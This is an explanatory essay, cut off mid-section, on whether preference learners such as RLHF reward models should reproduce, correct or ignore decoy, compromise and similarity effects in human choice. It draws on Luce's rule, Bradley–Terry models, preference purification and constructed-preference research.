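# Should preference learners reproduce decoy and compromise effects in human choice?

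## What the effects are and why they trouble systems that learn from choices

A context effect occurs when the other options on offer change how people choose between two options. Someone who wavers between two flats may settle on one of them after seeing a third that they would never rent. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have studied these effects since at least the 1970s, largely because the effects conflict with the standard models of choice. Preference learners, which are systems that learn what people value from what they choose, now use the same models. They include recommender systems and the reward models that developers use to score a language model's outputs. When people's choices depend on the menu, meaning the set of options offered, a preference learner must reproduce that dependence, correct for it, or draw no conclusion where it occurs.

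### Three effects on one pair of flats

Suppose two flats cost the same and differ only in size and commute. Flat A has 60 square metres and lies 40 minutes from work. Flat B has 40 square metres and lies 20 minutes from work. When 100 people choose between these two, they split evenly. (All the shares in this example are invented.)

Now a letting agent adds flat D, with 55 square metres and a commute of 45 minutes. A beats D on both attributes, but B does not, because D is larger than B. Adding D raises A's share of choices, although hardly anyone picks D. This is the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect or the asymmetric dominance effect. The new shares might be 60% for A, 38% for B and 2% for D. A is called the target, B the competitor and D the decoy. Real shifts can be larger. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, raised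 the share of a big bottle of olive oil from 42.5% to 69.9% by adding an underfilled bottle of the same size and price.

The agent could instead add flat C, which has 80 square metres and a 60-minute commute. C is no worse than A overall, but it is extreme, and it makes A the middle option. The compromise effect is A's resulting gain. Shares of 45 for A, 30 for B and 25 for C would show a weak form of the effect, because A has lost a few people to C but those who still choose A or B now favour A by three to two. In *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues call the effect "strong" only when the middle option's own share rises.

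Finally, suppose the third flat is S, with 62 square metres and a commute of 42 minutes. S is very similar to A, slightly better on one attribute and slightly worse on the other. Under the similarity effect, an added option takes choices mainly from the option it resembles, so the shares might become 28 for A, 46 for B and 26 for S. D and S both resemble A and differ from each other by only seven square metres and three minutes, yet adding D raises A's share while adding S lowers it. Davis-Stober and colleagues warn that the conditions for the effects can overlap, since an option can be both similar to another and inferior to it. Anyone who predicts a shift therefore has to specify which relation between the options will matter.

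### Luce's rule and the two conditions it implies

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule that gives every option i a positive strength vᵢ. The probability of choosing i from a menu S is that strength divided by the total strength on the menu:

P(i from S) = vᵢ / Σ vⱼ, where the sum runs over every option j in S.

With only two options this becomes vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model, published by Bradley and Terry in 1952 for paired comparisons. If each strength is written as v = e^r, the probability depends only on the difference between two scores:

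P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

The score r is the learner's estimate of latent utility, the stable, unobserved value assumed to lie behind the choices. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged.

Luce's rule has two consequences. The first is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. This follows because the sums cancel in the ratio of the probabilities of i and j on any menu, leaving vᵢ / vⱼ. (The name IIA also covers other conditions, and Davis-Stober and colleagues prefer "constant ratio rule" for this one.) The second is regularity, which means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one already there. This follows because a new option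 enlarges the sum in the denominator and leaves vᵢ unchanged. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) works through this algebra and concludes that the three context effects rule out Luce's model.

Regularity is a weaker condition than IIA. Every violation of regularity also violates IIA, but IIA can fail while regularity holds, as Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) note in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*. IIA implies regularity because it keeps the odds among the old options fixed. If a new option takes a share q, each old share is multiplied by 1 − q, so none can grow.

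The table compares the invented shares with those that Luce's rule would give if the third flat drew the same number of people.

| Third flat | Choose A | Choose B | Choose third flat | Odds of A to B | A and B under Luce's rule | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | – | 1.00 | 50 each | – |
| D, worse than A on both attributes | 60 | 38 | 2 | 1.58 | 49 each | IIA and regularity |
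| C, extreme | 45 | 30 | 25 | 1.50 | 37.5 each | IIA |
| S, near-twin of A | 28 | 46 | 26 | 0.61 | 37 each | IIA |

All three effects break IIA. The decoy effect also breaks regularity, because A's own share rises. The strong forms of the compromise and similarity effects break it too. *Deviations of rational choice* describes a camera experiment by Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson in which the result broke IIA but not regularity. People split about evenly between a cheap camera and a medium one. When an expensive camera was added, about half chose the medium one and a quarter chose each of the others. The medium camera's share stayed at about half, so regularity held, but its odds against the cheap camera doubled.

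The difference between the two conditions matters a good deal for a preference learner. A crowd of people with fixed rankings can break IIA. Davis-Stober and colleagues give a mix of four rankings, each held by a quarter of the crowd, that splits the crowd evenly on every pair and produces shares of a quarter, a half and a quarter in the full set, matching the camera shares. Two of the four groups would have to rank the medium camera last, which seems odd but is logically possible. But no mix of fixed rankings can make A's share rise when D is added, because anyone who likes A best among A, B and D also prefers A when only A and B are available.

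Many recent experiments leave out the two-option menu and compare two larger ones, one containing a decoy for A and the other a decoy for B. A shift between those menus always breaks IIA but can be consistent with regularity, as Davis-Stober and colleagues show. Under regularity, though, A's share can be higher with its own decoy than with B's decoy by at most the share that B's decoy attracts. So if 2% of people pick B's decoy, a 20-point shift in A's share is still evidence against fixed rankings.

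### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to Luce's rule is a thought experiment that goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. A traveller can go by car or by blue bus. The two have equal strengths, so the rule gives each a probability of 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical to the blue one. Its strength must be equal too, so the rule now gives each option a probability of 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or one third. Adding a duplicate bus has lowered the car's probability from a half to a third, and with ten buses it would be one eleventh.

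It is more believable that the car keeps its half and each bus gets a quarter. The odds of car to blue bus then move from 1:1 to 2:1, which breaks IIA, but no option gains, so regularity survives. This is the extreme case of the similarity effect, in which the added option is an exact copy instead of a close match. According to *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024), Debreu wrote about a Debussy quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony under different conductors. The buses appeared later, in work by Daniel McFadden in 1974.

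An example that Davis-Stober and colleagues trace to L. J. Savage suggests that the problem remains even if we collect only pairwise comparisons, so that no third option is ever present. A child is equally likely to choose a pony or a bicycle. A second bicycle is identical to the first except that it has a speedometer, and the child would choose it over the plain one by, say, 99 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so the child should also choose the bicycle with the speedometer over the pony by 99 to 1, though a speedometer is hardly worth that much. Blavatskyy cites the general theorem that pairwise choices fit a set of strengths if and only if the odds multiply this way for every three options. One score per option therefore cannot represent both the easy, lopsided choices people make between close substitutes and the hard, even choices they make between unlike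 things.

### How a reward model turns comparisons into scores

The Bradley–Terry model came into language model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces its use in RLHF to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which treated the model as a special case of Luce's rule.

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions.
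2. They collect comparisons. A person reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one.
3. They fit a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts it to reduce the loss −log P(chosen over rejected), where P comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. When the two scores are equal the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and climbs to 2.13 when it trails by two, so the largest corrections come from comparisons that the model gets badly wrong.
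4. They let the language model write new responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that the third step is maximum-likelihood estimation of a binary logit model. Economists use the same method to study choices between goods such as cars or holidays, but here the options are pieces of text. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on text, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert still gives it the leading role in matching models to human preferences about style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

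In this procedure, the reward model scores each response using only the prompt and that response, so the score stays the same whatever the alternatives were. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the method's limitations. People sometimes choose from more than two options, and image generators commonly let users pick one picture from several. But Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost all developers reduce the data to pairs of one chosen and one rejected item, whatever the interface.

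Suppose a learner turns each person's pick from the menu of A, B and D into a win over each of the two flats they passed over. The data then contain 60 wins of A over B and 38 of B over A, so the fitted score of A exceeds that of B by log(60/38), or 0.46. With the menu that includes S, B comes out ahead by 0.50, and with the plain pair the gap is zero. The gap changes even though A and B are the same flats and the 100 people may well be the same too. A learner that pools all three menus will fit some average of these gaps, and that average will depend on how often each menu came up.

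### Three meanings of "reproduce"

Whether a learner should reproduce such shifts depends on what "reproduce" means. A rental website might want to forecast how many people will take flat A when D is also on the page. Here, reproducing the effect means predicting the shifted choice, and the case for doing so is clear, because the forecast should be 60 and a model that respects IIA will give 49. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) likewise notes that when IIA fails, models that assume it can be badly wrong about choices from new menus.

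The website might instead want to know how much its users value A relative to B. It then has to allow for the shift when it infers values from the records, and being able to forecast choices well does not show how to do that. Seshadri and colleagues write an option's score on a given menu as the sum of a part that belongs to the option itself, a push or pull from each other option on the menu, and further terms for combinations of options. In the flat example, D raises A's score by 0.46 relative to B's. A forecaster needs the whole sum, but someone who wants the value of A has to decide which terms to keep. The algebra does not determine that choice, because the split into "intrinsic" and "contextual" parts becomes unique only after the modeller requires the terms of each kind to add up to zero across options, which is a convention and not evidence about what anyone wants.

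An assistant that rents a flat on a user's behalf could reproduce the shift and take A because D is on the list, or it could ignore D. A system that draws up the list can also put D there on purpose. Brendl and colleagues describe a restaurant owner who sells a large drink for $10 and a small one for $3, and who adds another small drink at $5 to move customers towards the $3 one. This owner needs an accurate forecast of the decoy effect. A learner designed to undo the effect needs the same forecast, because it must estimate the size of the shift before subtracting it.

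People who agree about what someone will choose can therefore still disagree about what a learner should infer from the choice and how it should act. There are four views. The first is that the shifts are errors, which a learner should model so that it can remove them from its estimate of what the person values. The second is that people form their values as they choose, so no value exists independently of the menu, and a learner that removes the shift also removes part of the value. The third is that the menu contains information and the shift is a sensible response to it, so a learner should keep the shift where the information is real. The fourth and most cautious is that a learner should learn only the preferences that hold across menus and draw no conclusions about the rest.

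## First view: the effects are errors, to be modelled and removed

The decoy effect is the strongest case for this view. Choosing between flats A and B means deciding whether 20 extra square metres are worth 20 extra minutes of commuting. The decoy, flat D, has no bearing on that decision, because it doesn't change the size or commute of either flat. If people switch from B to A when D is added to the list, D has probably changed how they compare the two flats, not what they want from a flat. A preference learner should then treat the shift as a predictable error, which it can model and subtract.

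A practical argument for removing the shift is that if an assistant that rents flats for people reproduces it, whoever writes the listings can steer the assistant. A letting agent who wants to fill A lists D. Another agent, who wants to fill B, lists a flat of 35 square metres with a 25-minute commute, which is worse than B on both attributes but closer to work than A. The assistant will lean towards A in the first case and towards B in the second, for the same user and the same two flats. This is easy for the agents to do, since the decoy works even if nobody rents it. An assistant that had removed the shift would make the same choice between A and B in both cases.

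The case for treating the other two effects as errors is weaker. The extreme flat C also leaves A and B as they were, but a quarter of the people in the earlier example wanted it, so some of the change in shares comes from people finding a flat they like better. When the near-twin S takes choices from A, there may be no error, because people who liked A have found a flat they like slightly better. A learner that treated every departure from Luce's rule as an error would remove some ordinary preferences along with the mistakes.

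### How economists correct inconsistent answers

Economists who use people's preferences to measure their welfare faced the same problem. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) quote this standard in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* and, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call the wider programme behind it preference purification. The analyst treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without them. By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, the decoy effect is an error, provided that a fully attentive person would ignore D.

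Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed a way to calculate such corrections. A typical case is a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's earlier survey answers. Such surveys measure how much a patient values a state of health, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). In one method, the patient is given the state and says what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be just as good as having that state for certain. In another, the patient is given the chance and names the state. If people maximised expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, the two methods would agree, but in practice the first usually gives higher values.

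Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In an invented example that ignores any distortion of probabilities, a patient values a certain health state at 0.7 and counts losses double. When answering the first question, the patient thinks of the state as something they already have. The gamble then offers a chance p of gaining 0.3, by reaching full health, and a chance 1 − p of losing 0.7, which feels like losing 1.4. The two balance when 0.3p = 1.4(1 − p), so p = 0.82. The standard formula gives a utility of 0.82, but an analyst who knows that the patient counts losses double can work back to 0.7.

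*Debiasing or regularisation?* (Sugden, 2022) describes the general procedure. The analyst fits a version of prospect theory, a model of how people choose under risk, to the survey answers, then keeps the estimated utilities and sets the parameters for loss aversion and probability distortion to 1, which removes their effect. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, this correction removed the gap between the two methods. Sugden accepts this as evidence that loss aversion causes the gap, but it does not show that the corrected figure is the patient's true utility. Bleichrodt and colleagues wrote that there is no gold standard for utility, and they recommended the correction only when nobody can interview the patient and ask them to reconsider their inconsistent answers.

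A 2013 model of consumer choice by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer is more closely related to decoys than hypothetical gambles with one's health are. Infante and colleagues also class it as purification. Shoppers in this model pay most attention to the attributes on which a product differs most from the menu's average. Adding an option changes the averages, so it can also change how much weight shoppers give each attribute. A "rational" shopper would use fixed weights. With enough observed choices, an analyst can recover these weights and treat them as what the shopper values.

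### Inferring what a biased agent wants

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the machine-learning version of this view. Algorithms that infer goals from behaviour usually assume that people choose the best action apart from random noise, but Evans and colleagues argue that human mistakes are systematic. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that assumes random noise will infer that this person values smoking, and may still predict their behaviour very well.

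They instead write a program that simulates a biased agent, leaving its utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise level as unknowns. They then use Bayes' rule to infer which combinations of these unknowns best explain what the agent did. They tested this on false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, but not on decoys or other context effects. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how steeply value falls. With k = 1 and delays in days, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which it values at only $55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, so it may plan to wait for the $110 and then take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

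In the most telling test, an agent moved around a small map with several places to eat. Over three trips, it went to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A model without the bias inferred that the agent preferred donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 0.59 probability that it preferred the cafe, because on its way there the agent had taken a detour that avoided a donut shop. The detour is hard to explain as random noise, but it makes sense for an agent that expects to give in to temptation.

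Evans and colleagues then showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them also inferred a preference for the cafe. This is weak support because, with a margin of error of seven points, the result is compatible with an even split. The test is also limited because it compares the model's inference with people's guesses about a fictional agent, and the researchers list finding a better standard as a priority. Results were clearer in a separate experiment, in which 120 participants had already seen the agent go to the cafe twice. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of what the agent did next. The study shows that a learner can infer a preference for an option the agent chose less often, at least when the learner's designers know which bias to include in the model.

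### A term for the decoy

The same approach can work for a decoy if the learner has a model of how decoys affect choice. Suppose A and B split the choices 50/50 on their own, and that adding D changes the shares to 65 for A, 35 for B and none for D. A learner that follows Luce's rule and trains only on the second menu will infer that A's score exceeds B's by ln(65/35), or about 0.62. Now give the learner one extra term, b, for an option that dominates a decoy:

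score of option i on a menu = uᵢ + b, if i is better than some other option on every attribute; otherwise just uᵢ.

With only A and B available, neither gets the extra term, so the equal shares imply that u_A = u_B. When D is present, A gets the extra term and the gap becomes u_A − u_B + b, which must equal 0.62. So b = 0.62, and the two utilities stay equal.

| Learner | Training data | Inferred utility gap, A over B | Predicted A/B split without D | Predicted A/B split with D |
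|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce | Menu with D only | 0.62 | 65/35 | 65/35 |
| Luce | Both menus, equally often | 0.30 | 57.5/42.5 | 57.5/42.5 |
| With decoy term | Both menus, equally often | 0 | 50/50 | 65/35 |

Only the learner with the decoy term correctly predicts choices from both menus. If an assistant chose flats using scores from a learner without that term, and each extra $10 of monthly rent lowered a flat's score by 0.1, the gap of 0.62 would lead it to pay up to $62 a month more for A than for B. It would do this on behalf of people who split evenly between the two flats when the rents were equal.

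The designer has assumed in advance that choices made without D show what people value. Any split of a score into intrinsic and contextual parts requires a decision of this kind. The learner would fit the same data equally well if A's utility exceeded B's by 0.62 and a distortion lowered A's score by the same amount whenever D was absent. Whether choice data can ever rule out such alternatives is a separate problem. Supporters of the first view reject this alternative on the grounds that being better than D is no reason to value A more than B.

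### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that such appeals often fail to identify a true preference. They cite an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which students who had already received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while those choosing between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, since it is hard to see why owning a mug for a few minutes should double its value, but we cannot tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

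In their view, purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Psychologists have not found such an agent. They can explain why a prominent product sells better by describing how prominence draws attention and how attention changes the weight given to each attribute. Calling one distribution of attention "correct" adds nothing to this explanation. Identifying the inner agent with slow, reflective thinking does not help either, because nobody has shown that such thinking produces complete and consistent preferences by itself.

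In a thought experiment by Infante and colleagues, Joe chooses cake when the cafeteria puts the cake at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is at the front. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but also has perfect information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If they don't, he makes no mistake in reasoning when he chooses what he feels like at the moment, even though that depends on the display. Someone who knows everything about two flats may likewise have no settled view on whether 20 square metres are worth 20 minutes. If D then leads them to choose A, they have not necessarily reasoned badly.

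Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a purified preference without supposing an inner agent exists. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance in general, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes these facts about the actual Joe as evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. He also suggested that experimenters could present the options in an unbiased way and see what people choose.

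In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer that Joe's regret also depends on context. He regrets the cake when he stands in front of a mirror, but he might have regretted having to eat fruit if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake. To treat his regret at the mirror as his true preference, we would already need to know in which context he weighs things correctly. They also doubt that there is a neutral way to ask people what they prefer. People sometimes choose one option over another but put a higher price on the rejected one when they value each separately, and neither procedure is obviously biased.

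Hausman has the stronger argument where a choice clearly defeats the person's own aims. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) defends correction on similar grounds, arguing that most of the biases that concern policymakers affect people's choice of means and may defeat their own ends. Infante and colleagues allow for such cases, for example a household that pays more than it needs to for the same electricity. Someone who rented D when A was available at the same price would be making a similar mistake. But someone who switches from B to A gets more space and gives up time, and may care about both. The shares give no evidence that the people who switched have a hidden ranking with B on top. Whether people disown such choices when they look back on them is an empirical question. Infante and colleagues therefore have the stronger case on the decoy effect. The equal utilities in the example may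 describe people who have not made up their minds, rather than people who value the two flats exactly equally.

Even so, a designer can remove the decoy's influence without believing in an inner rational agent. In what Sugden calls regularisation, someone deciding on other people's behalf fits a model to those people's actual choices, then adjusts it to meet standards of consistency that the decision-maker openly adopts. The calculation can be the same as Bleichrodt and colleagues', but the decision-maker does not claim to have found anyone's true preferences. Sugden thinks this suits public health planners and financial advisers acting for a client. An assistant that rents flats is in much the same position as the adviser. Its designer can set b to zero when the assistant acts, on the ground that a dummy listing should not affect how it spends the user's money. But the designer would not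 be entitled to tell a user who picks A with D on the screen that they have made a mistake.

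## Second view: values are formed in the act of choosing, so the effects belong to them

Someone who has never decided how many minutes of commuting they would accept for an extra 20 square metres has to decide when they rent a flat. On the second view this is normal, at least for difficult choices, so comparing A with D helps form the preference for A rather than distorting an existing one.

### Preferences built on the spot

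The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence for this view in his 1995 paper *The Construction of Preference*. The paper begins with a joke that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had applied to values. One baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says they are nothing until he calls them. Values might likewise be like body temperature, which people report with some bias, or like the multiplication table, which they simply know, or people might form them in the act of choosing. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third possibility. Preference purification assumes the first, in which a true value lies behind a biased report.

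Much of the evidence comes from asking for the same preference in two ways. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers at a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets such as these:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24;
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen ways such results might be artefacts and designed experiments to remove those possibilities, but the reversals remained.

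Slovic's explanation is that each question draws attention to different features. People who price a bet start from the amount they could win, because a price is also an amount of money, whereas people who choose between bets give more weight to the probabilities. A similar gap appears without gambling. In one study, 67% of respondents chose the more expensive of two road-safety programmes, which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in so that the two were equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the more expensive programme. It is hard to say which group's answers reflect the public's real preference.

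This evidence has limits. Experimenters eventually eliminated the reversals between bets in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The result doesn't show whether the traders discovered what they had wanted all along or learned to be consistent because of the penalties. Slovic also restricts the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. A person who has rented ten flats may know very well how much a shorter commute matters to them.

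The experiments also changed the question, whereas a decoy changes the set of options, but reasons play a role in both. In a 1975 study, Slovic had people adjust pairs of options until the two seemed equally good, and later asked them to choose between them. People tended to take the option that was better on the more important attribute, which is easy to justify, rather than choosing at random. A decoy can provide a justification too. Someone torn between A and B can find no decisive argument for either, but "A is bigger and closer than D" is at least a clear point in A's favour.

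### A formula in which the menu sets part of the value

Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, turned this idea into a model. The value of option x on menu S is

V(x, S) = Σᵢ βᵢvᵢ(x) + θ Σ R(x, y), where the second sum runs over every other option y in S.

The first part is an ordinary weighted sum of the option's attributes. In the second part, R(x, y) measures how well x does against y by dividing x's total advantage over y by the sum of its advantages and disadvantages. The model inflates disadvantages, and it inflates large ones proportionally more than small ones. The number θ sets how much these comparisons matter. If it is zero, the menu has no effect.

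For the flats in the earlier example, each square metre and each minute can count as one point, and a disadvantage of t points as t + t²/20, an inflation rule invented for this illustration. A beats B by 20 points on size and loses by 20 on commute, which counts as 40, so R(A, B) = 20/(20 + 40) = 0.33. B gets the same score against A. Against D, A has only advantages, so it scores the maximum of 1. B is 25 minutes closer than D but 15 square metres smaller, a disadvantage that counts as 26.25, so R(B, D) = 25/(25 + 26.25) = 0.49.

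| Menu | Comparison total for A | Comparison total for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| A, B and the decoy D | 1.33 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| A, B and the extreme flat C | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| A, B and the near-twin S | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

With θ at 0.9, A's lead with the decoy is 0.46, which matches the invented shares of 60 and 38. The formula also produces a compromise effect, because the middle flat is never at a very large disadvantage. The last row is a problem, because S helps A there, while under the similarity effect it should hurt A. Something else, such as people treating A and S as near substitutes, would have to outweigh that advantage.

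The formula does not by itself favour the second view. A designer who considers the shift an error can fit the formula, keep the first part and set θ to zero, much as one could remove the decoy term b. But in this model the weights βᵢ also depend on the background, which includes options the person saw earlier. Setting θ to zero therefore removes the influence of the current menu but not that of previous ones.

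*Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) goes further. In its basic model, an option's value is the sum of xₙ/(xₙ + yₙ) over every attribute n and every other option y on the menu. The sum has no separate term for the option itself, so an option with no rivals has a value of zero. If people valued things this way, a learner that subtracted the comparisons would have no value left to learn.

*Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* finds that prices depend less on context than choices do, so asking people for prices could reduce the menu's influence. The researchers tested their explanation by varying the market value of goods outside the context, which suggests that people who name a price consider more than the options in front of them. But this stability doesn't necessarily make prices a more accurate measure of what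 people value. The casino gamblers' prices favoured large prizes, which may also have been a distortion.

### The polite guest

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen defended some menu effects on different grounds in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) and *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). A dinner guest who would like an apple takes none when only one is left in the bowl, but takes one when there are two. She likes apples equally in both cases, but she does not want to take the last one.

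In another of Sen's examples, the guest does not want to take the largest slice of cake. She takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when the host adds a large one. To a learner that recorded only the sizes, her choices would look like a strong compromise effect, since the medium slice's share rises when a larger slice appears. If the learner then "corrected" the effect and served her the largest slice available, it would embarrass her.

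Sen concludes that we cannot tell whether a set of choices is irrational by checking it against a condition such as IIA. We also need to know what the person is trying to achieve, and sometimes the way they choose is part of what they care about. (He also points out that a menu can tell the chooser something, which is the basis of the third view.)

The learner can easily handle this type of case while still assuming stable values, by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options with separate scores. It could also separate "renting A" from "renting A when D is also available". But if we allow every such distinction, no choice can ever count as inconsistent, and we can't use a preference learned from one menu to predict choices from the next. The learner should therefore make a distinction only when there is some reason the person might care about it.

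Such a reason is hard to find with the flats. Nobody goes without because the tenant picks A, and the tenant's daily life in A is the same whether or not D was on the list. The guest can explain her choice by saying that only one apple was left. Saying that A is better than D explains why the tenant didn't take D, but not why they chose A over B, which also has a better commute than D. Perhaps the tenant has to justify the choice to a partner and values having a simple argument, but that benefit is small and unusual. Sen's argument is therefore a reason to keep some shifts that look like compromise effects, but it gives little support to the decoy effect. The case for keeping the decoy effect depends on Slovic's claim that there was no settled preference between A and B for D to disturb.

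### Machines that imitate human deliberation

Some AI researchers try to reproduce how people decide as well as the decisions they reach. In *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions* (2022), Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues built an agent that has to reach a goal while respecting rules, like a driver who is late but should not speed. It moves across a grid, with a small penalty for each step and a much larger one for each broken rule. The agent has two ready-made policies, one that takes the fastest route and one that respects the rules, and it needs a way to combine them at each step.

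The researchers compared three ways of doing so. A greedy agent takes whichever action scores highest under either policy. A weighted-average agent mixes the two policies' probabilities and draws an action from the mixture. The third uses multialternative decision field theory (MDFT), a psychological model in which attention moves back and forth between attributes, here speed and safety, while preferences for the actions build up. In 100 randomly generated grids, the MDFT agent took shorter paths and broke fewer rules than the weighted-average agent, whatever the weights.

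Loreggia and colleagues then asked 185 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between roads at the intersections of a nine-by-nine grid. Each road had one score for speed and another for safety, and each intersection received about 21 answers. The researchers used the answers to simulate 200 "human" paths. The MDFT agent's paths were closer to these than the weighted-average agent's at every setting, and were closest when attention went to safety 80% of the time.

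This is decent evidence that MDFT predicts such choices better than a weighted average does, but it does not test context effects, because nobody added a road to a menu and measured how choices between the other roads changed. The "human" paths also combine answers from many people, none of whom travelled the whole route. Part of MDFT's advantage may come from choosing less randomly, since it builds up support for an action before taking it, while the weighted-average agent draws its actions at random from a mixture.

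The compromise effect does appear in one of their proofs. Suppose three actions score 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 on speed, and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 on safety. Any weighted average gives the middle action 1/3. The other two always add up to 2/3, so at least one of them gets 1/3 or more, and the middle action can never be the sole favourite. MDFT can make it the favourite, as people often do. Loreggia and colleagues count this as an advantage because they want to predict people, partly to warn those who are about to act unethically. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues describe an earlier version of the project in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), where they write of capturing people's "sometimes irrational decisions". Neither paper argues that an assistant should act on a preference because a decoy or an extreme option produced it.

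In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) focus more on the process itself, studying how people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Earlier interviews had shown that people use shortcuts. Some care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many, and some count the features that favour each patient. The researchers' model therefore first learns a rule for turning each feature into points, then combines the points with a fixed rule such as Bradley–Terry.

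They derive this structure from axioms about choices between pairs:

1. The order in which the two options appear makes no difference.
2. The probabilities for x against y and for y against z determine the probability for x against z.
3. For any option, there is another that would produce any given probability of choice.
4. The effect of changing two features can be worked out from the effects of changing each one alone. A weaker version lets certain features alter how the others count.

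Together, the first three imply that each option has a single score and that the difference between two scores determines the probability of choice. This score is the same kind of latent utility that a reward model assumes, though the curve linking scores to probabilities need not be the Bradley–Terry one. Cousins and colleagues use Luce's rule for choices among more than two options, so their model cannot produce a decoy effect. They call a rule "contextual" when it depends on other features of the same patient, not on the other patients available.

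They fitted a separate model to each of 55 participants in two studies and to five simulated decision-makers. The version with a probabilistic output correctly predicted 90% of the choices held back for testing in both studies. Ordinary logistic regression, which gives every feature a fixed weight, scored 90% and 89%. The gain in accuracy was negligible for real people and only a little larger for the simulated ones (89% against 85%).

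The model's main advantage is that its rules are easier to read. For one participant, it learned a rule in which the years of life a transplant would add mattered only if the patient had no dependents, a pattern that logistic regression did not capture. It also recovered the rules that the researchers had programmed into a simulated decision-maker, though it was designed to find rules of that kind. We cannot check whether the rules it recovered for real participants are the ones they used.

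Cousins and colleagues say their axioms describe an ideal process that a person would like to follow without internal or external constraints. They ask whether excluding human departures from this process aligns a system with how people actually decide or with an idealised version, and they see merit in both. A designer who copies how people weigh a patient's features need not also copy context effects.

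### Against preferences as the target

If people construct their preferences from something more basic, perhaps AI systems should aim at that instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a preference is the last step of a longer process. People first evaluate the options by several standards, such as comfort, cost or honesty. They then weigh these standards against one another, if they can, and decide. The weighing depends on the situation and sometimes fails. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom may find neither option better and still not consider them equal, which a single score per option cannot represent.

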